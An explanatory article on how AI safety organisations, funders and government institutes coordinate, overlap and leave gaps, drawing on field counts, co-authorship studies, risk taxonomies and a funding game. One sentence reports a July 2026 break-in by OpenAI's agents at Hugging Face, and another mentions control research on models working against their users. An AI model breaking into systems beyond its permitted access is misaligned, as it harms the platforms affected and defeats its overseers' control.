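# Coordination among organisations with partly divergent goals in AI safety and other safety-critical fields

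## What is coordination, and which organisations work on AI risk?

Organisations coordinate when they adjust their plans to one another's. Two laboratories coordinate when they agree which of them will test which product. Two charities also coordinate if they read each other's grant lists and move their own money in response, even if their staff never meet. Cooperation goes further than coordination, because an organisation accepts a loss or a limit that benefits others, usually in return for the same from them. For example, a company might hold a product back until it has passed a safety test, on the understanding that its rivals will do the same. Both are harder when organisations have only partly shared goals, meaning that they want some of the same outcomes but disagree about others, or about which should come first.

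Organisations that try to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) are in that position. They worry about harms ranging from biased decisions and lost jobs to engineered pandemics and AI systems that people can no longer control. An AI risk organisation is any body whose work includes reducing such harms, even if this is not its main business. The term covers both the safety staff of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) and campaigners who want those companies to stop.

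### Kinds of AI risk organisation

Safety teams inside frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can study models before anyone outside the company has seen them, and they have some say in how the company trains them. They also work for a business that has to sell those models.

Independent evaluators test models that other organisations have built. A leading one is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Beth Barnes founded after leaving OpenAI in 2022. METR assesses new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In August 2026 it had 35 staff and was struggling to recruit at salaries of up to $503,000 a year, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), 金融界's Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Barnes said METR could raise the money it needed but was short of people.

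Research non-profits choose their own questions. Redwood Research studies AI control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if the model is working against its users. It runs on a $36 million grant (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). It also investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Center for AI Safety in the United States also does research, but spends part of its effort supporting other people's research. Its *Field Building Projects* lists workshops, competitions and fellowships, which it runs because it considers AI safety "beyond any single research lab".

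University groups do similar research on smaller budgets. Two of them are the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Few universities can afford the computing power that the largest models need, and most new AI PhD graduates now go into industry.

Policy institutes work on what governments and companies should do. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, took a record seventy-four people into its three-month fellowship in 2025, and alumni of its programmes moved that year to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Such moves mean that some people in rival or unconnected organisations already know each other, which probably helps those organisations coordinate informally.

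Campaign groups try to change public opinion and law. PauseAI presses governments to pause AI development. Humans First is a conservative group chaired by Amy Kremer, a former leader of the Tea Party movement. The group began as an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety, according to The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026).

Funders decide which of these organisations can exist. The most influential is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Justen estimates in *A guide to the AI tribes* that it has directed more than $530 million to reducing risks from advanced AI since 2016. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes a different sort of funder, Manifund, as an open platform where every grant is public, individual grant-makers decide independently, and money can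 arrive within days.

Government institutes give states their own expertise. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no power to enforce rules. The European AI Office can enforce rules under the European Union's AI Act.

These kinds of organisation overlap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the split between research communities, took its sample of AI safety papers from a list that includes Meta, Google Research and Anthropic as well as the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small non-profit. Different kinds of organisation can also work together on a single text. Reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and also from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the African Centre for Technology Studies.

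### How large the field is

The most detailed public count of AI safety organisations is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. It lists 70 organisations that do technical work, such as testing models or studying their internal mechanisms, and 45 (49 in a revised list) that do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Together they had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, up from McAleese's estimate of 400 in 2022. More than half of the technical organisations have five people or fewer, and only ten have more than fifteen.

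McAleese looked for organisations using Google searches and the AI research tool Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. These estimates were guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

Readers of the analysis found both overcounts and omissions. The first list included Apart Research twice, and a member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge pointed out that only perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant risks. The omissions look larger. An academic in technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many university researchers, most Chinese institutes and much work under the label "responsible AI". McAleese accepted the point about the label.

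Estimates of how many people work on safety at frontier developers depend heavily on the definition of safety work. McAleese's tables give OpenAI 15 technical and 10 governance staff. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading companies. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of the column, puts the total at about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. OpenAI did hire in the months between the two counts, but the eightfold difference must come mostly from different definitions of safety work.

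Partial evidence for 2026 suggests growth. Job postings related to AI safety rose 91% in twelve months, according to LinkedIn figures in InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. However, that category is broad enough to include analysts who enforce child-protection rules. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has estimated that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their makers did not intend). The 2025 figure of 1,100 is best treated as a minimum.

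### The camps, and four meanings of "divergent goals"

The public debate about AI has more than two sides, as McQue (2026) stressed in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for American public radio. Justen sorts the American debate of 2025 into four main camps. The AI safety camp fears catastrophe from powerful systems, though its concerns now include job loss and concentrated power. The ethics and bias camp, which grew out of research on algorithmic discrimination, focuses on harms AI already causes and has merged into a wider left-leaning opposition to the technology. The "Tech Right" of investors and their political allies wants faster development and little regulation. Populist supporters of Donald Trump distrust the technology companies and worry about jobs, children and religion. None of these camps is stable. Axios (2026) reported that in May 2026 the populist Steve Bannon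 and more than 60 allies asked Trump to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. A month later, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) described the pro-AI side as splitting over whether national security justifies restricting access to advanced models. Funding has shifted too. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's president, reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force.

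"Divergent goals" can mean that two AI risk organisations hold different ultimate values. Effective altruism, which shaped Coefficient Giving, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It came to give great moral weight to people who do not yet exist. On that view, human extinction is worse than almost anything else because it also prevents all later lives. A populist campaigner whose first concern is the traditional family may support the same law as an effective altruist but rank the harms quite differently, and no forecast about AI would settle that disagreement.

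Other disagreements are about facts. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humans soon lose control of AI development. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think AI is a "normal technology", transformative as electricity was, and not a superintelligence in the making. The two sides disagree about how dangerous AI will be and how soon, but they have written a joint piece on where they agree. Many disagreements involve both beliefs and values. For example, among ethics researchers who object to the attention that extinction receives, some doubt the danger and others think the people AI harms today have a stronger claim to that attention.

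Organisations can also share a goal and similar beliefs about the danger but choose opposite strategies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, reportedly because they did not trust its leaders to take safety seriously enough, and built a competing company. Justen describes their defenders' argument that only a company at the frontier can do or apply the necessary research, set a standard that competitors feel pressure to match, and warn governments with authority if something goes wrong. Critics who share the fear reply that Anthropic is one more company advancing a dangerous technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the opposite approach, offering a draft treaty under which a coalition of states would hold back such development, gather intelligence, and inspect one another at short notice.

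Finally, organisations have an interest in money, reputation and survival. Stan reports that the next wave of AI safety funding, $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings by AI companies. An organisation that hopes for some of that money has a reason to want the listings to go well, whatever its researchers think of the companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and reportedly moved the stake, by then worth more than $500 million, into a separate non-profit vehicle in early 2025. (Justen works for an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, and discloses it.) Reputation matters to the developers as well. According to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried, Anthropic's staff know its brand strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell strategy from interest, because the argument that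 a careful company must stay at the frontier also supports that company's growth, and sincere and cynical people would word it the same way.

### Degrees of working together

How closely two organisations should work together is a separate question from how far their goals agree. The brief *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a four-step scale of cooperation for the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. Both bodies develop ways to evaluate general-purpose AI and watch for new risks. Their powers and experience differed when the brief appeared in March 2025. The British institute had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office, which supervises compliance with the AI Act, had not yet run a technical evaluation.

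| Step | What the two bodies do | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Act independently | Information is sensitive, joint work would cost more than it gives, or priorities differ | Testing unreleased models for threats to national security |
| Communication | Inform each other, without expecting the other to change anything | Both gain from shared knowledge and little of it is sensitive | Passing on reports of AI incidents |
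| Coordination | Adapt their activities so that results are compatible and needless duplication falls | One body has specialised skills that the other can use | Agreeing who evaluates which systems |
| Collaboration | Work jointly on a common problem | Neither can solve it alone, or it is urgent | Testing released models together |

Collaboration also requires each side to adjust its plans, so it is a close form of coordination in the ordinary sense. Moving closer on this scale is not always better. Thurnherr and colleagues place different parts of one activity at different steps. The two bodies might test a released model together and share their testing tools, but each keep private any test that depends on a company's secrets. Organisations may also need to stay separate for political reasons. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United Kingdom declined to sign a statement that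 many EU members signed, and no technical arrangement between the two bodies would have changed that.

Their main suggestion for coordination is a division of labour, with the British institute leading on new evaluation methods and the AI Office on standard methods that regulators can apply. They recognise that this could fail if one side's results are useful only in its own jurisdiction, because the other would have given up work of its own and received little in return. The scale also leaves out what each body gives up, since it measures only how closely they work together. Two competitors could each promise to delay a dangerous model and then hardly speak again, which would be a demanding form of cooperation with almost no joint work.

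### Duplication, gaps and free riders

Duplication occurs when organisations do work so similar that one could have used the other's result. The British institute has made good progress on tests of whether a model would help someone to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the AI Office built the same tests from scratch, it would duplicate that work. Duplication is sometimes worthwhile. Where a method is uncertain, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that both bodies interpret the same results separately, so that each can catch what the other missed. Duplication that lowers the chance of failure in this way is called redundancy.

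A gap is work that several organisations want done and none does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies one in general terms, saying that the existing science of trustworthy AI does not adequately cover some severe risks. People often use the word more loosely, for work that is being done but is short of money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots campaigning "not covered", but the article lists groups that do it. Gates also founded one such group, which is a reason for some caution about the claim that the area is underfunded but does not refute it.

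A free rider benefits from others' safety work without doing its share. By Olson's count, xAI had two or three people working full-time on safety when OpenAI had about 200. xAI can read whatever safety research its competitors publish, and it also benefits if their precautions prevent an accident that would have turned the public against all of them. Headcount alone does not prove free riding, since a small team may be using other people's methods well and a large one may be doing little. But companies have a clear incentive to free ride, because the company that does the research pays for it and the others can use it for free once it is published.

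## How much do AI risk organisations overlap?

Researchers have mostly measured overlap among AI risk organisations by looking at who publishes with whom, what the organisations write about and how many similar products exist. These measures suggest where duplication is likely, and in a few places they come close to showing it, but counting duplicated work would require a close comparison of individual projects.

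### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the split between the AI safety and AI ethics communities in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking") or 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias"). They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was something else, which left 6,442.

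A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number it matches from the safety and ethics lists, so three safety terms and one ethics term give 0.75. Papers that score 1 count as pure safety (2,874 papers), those that score 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and the remaining 609 as mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

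Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations joined people on the same side. This figure needs care because 2,328 of these 4,564 authors, just over half, are mixed, meaning they write about both safety and ethics. The separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) are consistent with 83.1% if Roytburg and Miller either ignored ties to mixed authors or assigned each mixed author to one side. If so, the 83.1% figure does not treat mixed authors, the largest group in the network, as a separate group.

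Roytburg and Miller also asked how far the connection between the two communities depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links, but their detailed results are for authors, and the best-connected 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the chains. They then removed the best-connected authors and repeated the calculations.

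| Authors removed | Collaborations on the same side | Chains through the top 5% of authors | The same, with labels shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

The one-sidedness of collaboration rises as linking authors are removed, reaching 90.7% after 400 removals. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the bridge between safety and ethics is extremely fragile, but the last column makes that hard to accept. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled so that they mean nothing, a few authors still carry nearly as many of the chains, and their share falls at about the same rate. Dependence on a few prolific people seems to be mostly a feature of the whole network.

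AI safety and AI ethics researchers are somewhat further apart in the co-authorship network than expected by chance. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs do, so ethics researchers are slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

Collaboration within AI safety looks denser. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students at Columbia University, maps 1,815 people who wrote 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 and worked at 363 institutions. It links people who wrote a paper together. Each link from a paper with *n* authors weighs 1/√(*n* − 1), so a link from a ten-author paper counts for a third of one from a two-author paper. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. People who have published from more than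 one institution make up under 10% of the authors but over 60% of those who do most to connect the rest, and most of them changed sector in mid-career.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more of the 200 papers than any other institutions, but they rank far below elite universities on a measure of co-authorship ties to well-connected institutions. This suggests that they may be duplicating work, because researchers who write mainly with colleagues have fewer chances to learn that a competitor is working on the same problem, although they can still read the competitor's papers. Duplication would be hardest to spot in unpublished work, which doesn't appear in co-authorship networks.

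Readers objected to the sample. The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark work and checking their list against four reading lists, so the network reflects what insiders regard as the canon. One reader pointed out that the training programme MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole sample. Such programmes draw mentors from universities and companies, and their fellows may list a university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed this was possible and planned to test a larger sample, but they defended choosing by hand, arguing that selecting by keyword would misrepresent such a fragmented field.

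### Which subjects they share

Two groups that never write together may be dividing the work sensibly or repeating it, and the only way to find out is to look at what their papers say. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, taken from an existing collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. They had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously it discusses the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combines the two fields' concerns). They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes, one for each combination of high or low engagement and high or low integration.

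| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from omission. A technical paper on making image classifiers more reliable would be counted as disengaged just because it didn't mention ethics. The scores are also rough. When the two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the higher figures are not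 an independent check.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closer to measuring overlap when they listed the risks and remedies that each field studies. One of them then assigned every paper up to three categories from the combined lists. The safety lists supplied 17% of the categories assigned to disengaged ethics papers, and the ethics lists supplied 28% of those assigned to disengaged safety papers. Researchers who pay no attention to the other field therefore write about its subjects fairly often, though these percentages depend on one person's reading of titles and abstracts.

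Ethics and safety researchers both study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poorly documented data and malicious use, but they often ask different questions about them. On opaque models, ethics researchers study whether people can act on the explanation they receive for an automated decision, while safety researchers try to work out which internal mechanisms produce a model's behaviour, so neither group could simply have used the other's answer.

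Work on evaluation looks more like duplication. AI ethics and AI safety researchers have both argued that tests often fail to measure what they are meant to measure. Ethics researchers have made this argument about benchmarks, and safety researchers have made it about tools for reading a model's internal states. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity for the two fields to work together is a joint account of what evaluations can establish. They also warn of "reinvention", where one field rediscovers the other's concepts without citing them, but they do not count how often this happens.

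### Risk taxonomies and incident databases

Organisations' products are easier to compare than their research programmes. One such product is the risk taxonomy, a structured list of the ways AI might cause harm. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents that offer one. It excludes documents that only discuss somebody else's classification, so nearly all of the 74 propose their own. It also excludes taxonomies in languages other than English and those for a single sector, so the true number is higher. The collection began in August 2024 with 43 taxonomies, and MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records three later rounds of additions.

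Slattery and colleagues sorted the 1,725 risks in these documents into 24 types. The average taxonomy covers eight types and the broadest covers twenty, but coverage is uneven. More than three-quarters of the taxonomies cover socioeconomic and environmental harm, while 7% cover dangers from many AI systems interacting and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found little work on interacting systems. Of the 163 papers in their three rarer modes, only six dealt with whether systems that are safe individually are also safe together.

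Seventy-four similar taxonomies suggest a good deal of duplication, which Slattery and colleagues hope their collection will reduce. The number alone overstates the problem, because some taxonomies serve different purposes. The nine added in December 2025, for example, include one about robots and another about AI systems that carry out scientific research. But two of the nine were built from public reports of real incidents (499 involving generative AI and 135 involving chatbots), so those two teams could probably have shared at least some of the reading.

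Several organisations also collect incident reports. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public collection, accept submissions from anyone and review them before publication. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 entries and AIAAIC held 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), and the two arranged their data differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a third collection. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 9,218 incidents in the OECD's monitor and 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. The OECD also listed 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

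Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database draw on substantially the same news sources, but they have not matched the entries. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories automatically and may treat reports more than four days apart as separate events. One incident can therefore appear several times, so the monitor does not necessarily cover six times as much. At the AI Incident Database, volunteers send in most of the material and human editors decide what counts, sometimes grouping related events under one title. Researchers who want breadth would choose the monitor and those who want clean records would choose the database, so maintaining both is not simply wasted work. According to its founder, Sean McGregor, the database also helped to lay the foundations of the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents.

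McGregor (2026) concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that, after eight years, companies and governments have not pooled their own records of AI failures with his as he had hoped, partly because companies fear that the records would be used against them in court. The law does little to bring these records together. Under the EU's AI Act, companies report serious incidents to different authorities depending on the type of system, and Mengesha and colleagues note that no authority has a duty to combine or publish the reports. Several collections therefore gather the same newspaper stories, while the most detailed evidence of what went wrong stays inside the companies.

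### Government institutes

Overlap among government institutes is easier to document, because governments publish the institutes' mandates. The European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute share four of the six functions that Thurnherr and colleagues compared, including membership of an international network of institutes. The other two functions are regulatory and belong only to the AI Office. Thurnherr and colleagues also listed fifteen activities that both bodies share, from setting risk thresholds to training researchers. A shared mandate makes duplication possible but doesn't show that it is happening, because a body may not yet be doing everything its mandate allows.

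The international network, founded in 2024, brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

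The third exercise dealt with AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Members divided some of the work, and the AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The United States belongs to the network but is not among the nine participants that UK AISI named.

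In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name to reflect a focus on measurement, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator (UKTN, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*, 2025). Its first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), advises independent evaluators on how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities.

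Members have also split up some of the unsettled questions, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when time and money are short. So far this division of labour has produced only three short articles.

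The American institute drafted guidance on automated evaluation before the network published its own. The network's guidance builds on the American document and adds advice for independent evaluators, so the two only partly overlap. The United States has also kept its own priorities. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

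There is more activity outside the network, and it is less organised. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained in 2026 of a "cacophony" of government efforts, including a Japanese-led project in the G7 group of rich democracies, European legislation, American evaluations (some classified) and a United Nations panel with its own principles. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the network began. CEPA is right that many bodies are involved, but showing that they repeat one another's tests would require a list of which models each had tested and for what, and much of that information is confidential.

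### Proposals without a champion

Gaps are harder to count than duplicates, because work that nobody does produces no papers or databases. Some people in AI policy call a proposal "orphaned" when researchers have developed it but nobody takes it to the officials who could adopt it. One advocate has listed eleven such proposals, and estimates that the field has at least three researchers for every advocate.

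Some of the eleven may not strictly be gaps, since a proposal without a champion may also have few supporters. A critic of the catalogue replied that there should be many more proposals than drafted laws, because some ideas that first look promising prove impractical or harmful. On that view, the field may have been right to drop a proposal that has no champion. But unless someone records why a proposal was dropped, outsiders cannot tell whether it failed on its merits or nobody had time to promote it.

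International "red lines", meaning agreed limits that no AI developer may cross, have much broader support. Leading companies accepted the general idea at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and governments that distrust each other still share an interest in preventing the worst outcomes. But the lines remained too vague to apply, and few of the many organisations that wanted them were working out exactly where they should lie. The French Center for AI Safety took up that work.

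## Why do overlaps and gaps arise?

Overlaps and gaps mostly come from decisions that make sense for the organisation making them. A research group hires only as many people as its senior staff can supervise, so some of those it rejects start another group in the same subject. Two funders each leave a promising project to the other, so neither funds it. Better information would prevent some of this, but organisations often have reasons to keep their plans private, and some would not change their plans even if they knew what everyone else was doing.

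### Why people start new groups

In 2023 the founder of a new AI safety organisation argued for starting many more, because existing groups were turning away people who could do useful work and were growing too slowly to take them in. The founder guessed that there were between 2 and 20 suitable people for every available place. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one includes those who would need up to half a year and good mentoring. Both are based on one hiring round and on seeing who failed to get into training programmes and leading laboratories. The founder admitted that they had no solid method and that they had a stake in the conclusion.

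One researcher used to favour expanding existing groups that had too many good applicants, but changed their mind after talking to people at several AI safety organisations. Large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistake can damage the reputation of all the others. Expanding also saves less on management than the researcher had expected.

New groups often start close to others' existing work. A common objection to the 2023 argument was that the field lacked good research plans, not organisations. The founder replied that a new group could spend its first year or so repeating or extending other people's research, or taking on projects that established groups wanted to hand over, and develop its own ideas later. This is a reasonable way to learn, but a wave of new organisations doing it will duplicate some work.

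The founder also thought that the field would lose little even if more than half of the new groups failed, because many of their staff would otherwise not have worked on AI safety. This argument is more convincing for junior staff than for senior staff. An April 2026 review of hiring projected that research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, but found a shortage of experienced researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher who leaves to start a group may therefore be very hard to replace.

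Training programmes produce founders directly. MATS reports that 10% of its participants from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. Most such programmes select for research ability, and incubators and funders then look for the credibility that comes from a research career. This gives the field a steady supply of new research groups, but according to the 2026 review, organisations struggle to find heads of operations, research managers and experienced political operators. The same recruitment route can therefore contribute to both overlaps and gaps.

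Even the work of helping others start organisations has become crowded. In the 2026 conversation *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen describes young people who hear that a lot of money is coming and want to help distribute it, when projects and people with good ideas are what is scarce. The other speaker, Oliver Habryka of the discussion site LessWrong, has advised about two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they had never produced valuable work in the field. Habryka made an exception for the incubator Chen was starting at the time.

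### Funders and their favourite designs

For years, most of the money for new organisations came from a few sources. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, quickly became the field's main grant-maker after 2016 and had awarded $330 million by 2023. Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that having only a handful of funders, and of recruitment routes from major English-speaking universities, led organisations to copy a design that had worked before. These organisations do fairly academic research, publicise it, and then take it to policymakers. Leicht thinks the design served the field well when few officials had heard of AI risk. It also left many generalist groups commenting on the same range of issues, and very few that specialise in one area of policy or that a political party would regard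 as its own.

Leicht relies on observation, not a count of organisations. But the convergence could plausibly happen without any funder asking for it. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" If many groups plan with the same funder in mind, their plans will tend to look alike.

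Gaps can appear where the main funder is unable or unwilling to pay. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) appealed for other donors partly because Coefficient Giving's main donor was not well placed to support some areas and organisations. Lewars says that some funders can't or won't support, for example, the type of American non-profit that has more freedom to lobby.

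Other gaps persist because nobody applies for money that funders would gladly provide. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, by Coefficient Giving staff, estimates that perhaps most helpful activities have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries, software to secure AI development, and better model specifications (documents that set out how a model should behave). Funders can look for founders themselves, but this takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, also from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals to free staff for this search. One 2026 estimate puts the number of AI safety grant-makers worldwide at 30 to 60.

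### Secrecy, reputation and credit

Organisations can't avoid repeating work they don't know about. Developers keep some research private for commercial reasons. Safety groups also have reason to withhold findings, because a discovery about how models work may help somebody build a more powerful one. The 2023 case for new organisations advised groups to weigh this danger before publishing and to limit who sees their results if necessary. This caution may be right, but it leaves others working on problems that somebody has already solved.

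Organisations may also stay apart to avoid being blamed for one another's mistakes. Leicht's example is SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most capable AI models. Some safety groups campaigned hard for it, and when the campaign backfired, most of the others suffered too, because politicians saw them all as one movement. Leicht would like groups to specialise and to disagree in public, so that one could ally with trade unions while another worked with national security officials. This would probably lead to some repeated research, since neither group could rely too visibly on the other.

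The credit for being first draws researchers to the same questions. Campos and Schiff imagine a researcher, Alice, working on a problem that ten other teams are also studying. If Alice stopped, one of them might well find the same answer, so a grant to Alice may add little to the field. Yet if Alice finishes first, she gets the publication and the reputation. A crowded question can therefore remain attractive to each researcher, and each has a reason not to tell the others how far they have got. It is hard to know how much this matters in AI safety, because researchers also choose popular questions because they are important.

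### Disagreement about what works

Campos and Schiff explain why results rarely settle arguments about strategy on extreme AI risks, as they eventually do in many other fields. Extinction could happen only once, and if it never happens, nobody will be able to say whose work prevented it. Environmental campaigners can measure wildlife, water quality or carbon dioxide, but funders of AI safety have to rely on indirect signs of progress, which they choose according to the strategy they already believe in.

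Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI shows how such an argument can continue indefinitely. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over how it handled safety. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant, so the company's later history can't settle the argument.

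People who all want to prevent a catastrophe can fund opposing work. Disagreement also affects what counts as an overlap, since two groups that look like duplicates to an outsider may each think the other's method is useless.

Telling organisations about one another's plans therefore has a limited effect. An advocate who had tried to build coordination among American AI safety groups found the effort somewhat helpful, but did not expect shared information to make the groups choose a single task and move to it, because they have different funders, principles and interests.

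### Two funders and one project

Organisations can neglect or duplicate work even when they agree about its value. Suppose two funders, A and B, each have 100 units of money. A shared project needs 100 units, and any money beyond that achieves nothing. Both funders value each useful unit spent on it at 3. Each funder also has a private project, which it values at 2 per unit and the other values at nothing.

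If A pays for the shared project alone, both funders gain 3 × 100 = 300 from it. B can still spend its own 100 units on its private project and gain another 2 × 100 = 200, so A ends up with 300 and B with 500. If neither pays for the shared project, each gets 200 from its private one. If both pay in full, each gets only 300, because the second 100 units add nothing.

| Value to A, value to B | B pays for the shared project | B pays for its private project |
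|---|---|---|
| A pays for the shared project | 300, 300 | 300, 500 |
| A pays for its private project | 500, 300 | 200, 200 |

They could also split the cost. Each would then get 300 from the shared project and 2 × 50 = 100 from its private one, or 400 in all. Their combined total is 800, the same as when one funder pays alone, but divided equally.

Each funder would most like the other to pay. If A is sure that B will pay, A does best to keep its money for its private project, and if A is sure that B won't, A does best to pay. Suppose they can't communicate and nothing marks out either as the one who should pay. Let *q* be the probability that B pays in full. A gets 300 if it pays, whatever B does. If A doesn't pay, it gets 500 with probability *q* and 200 otherwise, an average of 200 + 300*q*. The two choices are equally good for A when 200 + 300*q* = 300, so *q* = 1/3, and the same reasoning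 applies to B.

When each funder pays with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. Economists call this a mixed equilibrium. The chance that neither pays is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the chance that both pay is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Exactly one pays in only the remaining 4/9 of cases. Each funder gets 300 on average, compared with 400 if they had split the cost. Real funders are often uncertain about one another in roughly this way, though they don't choose at random.

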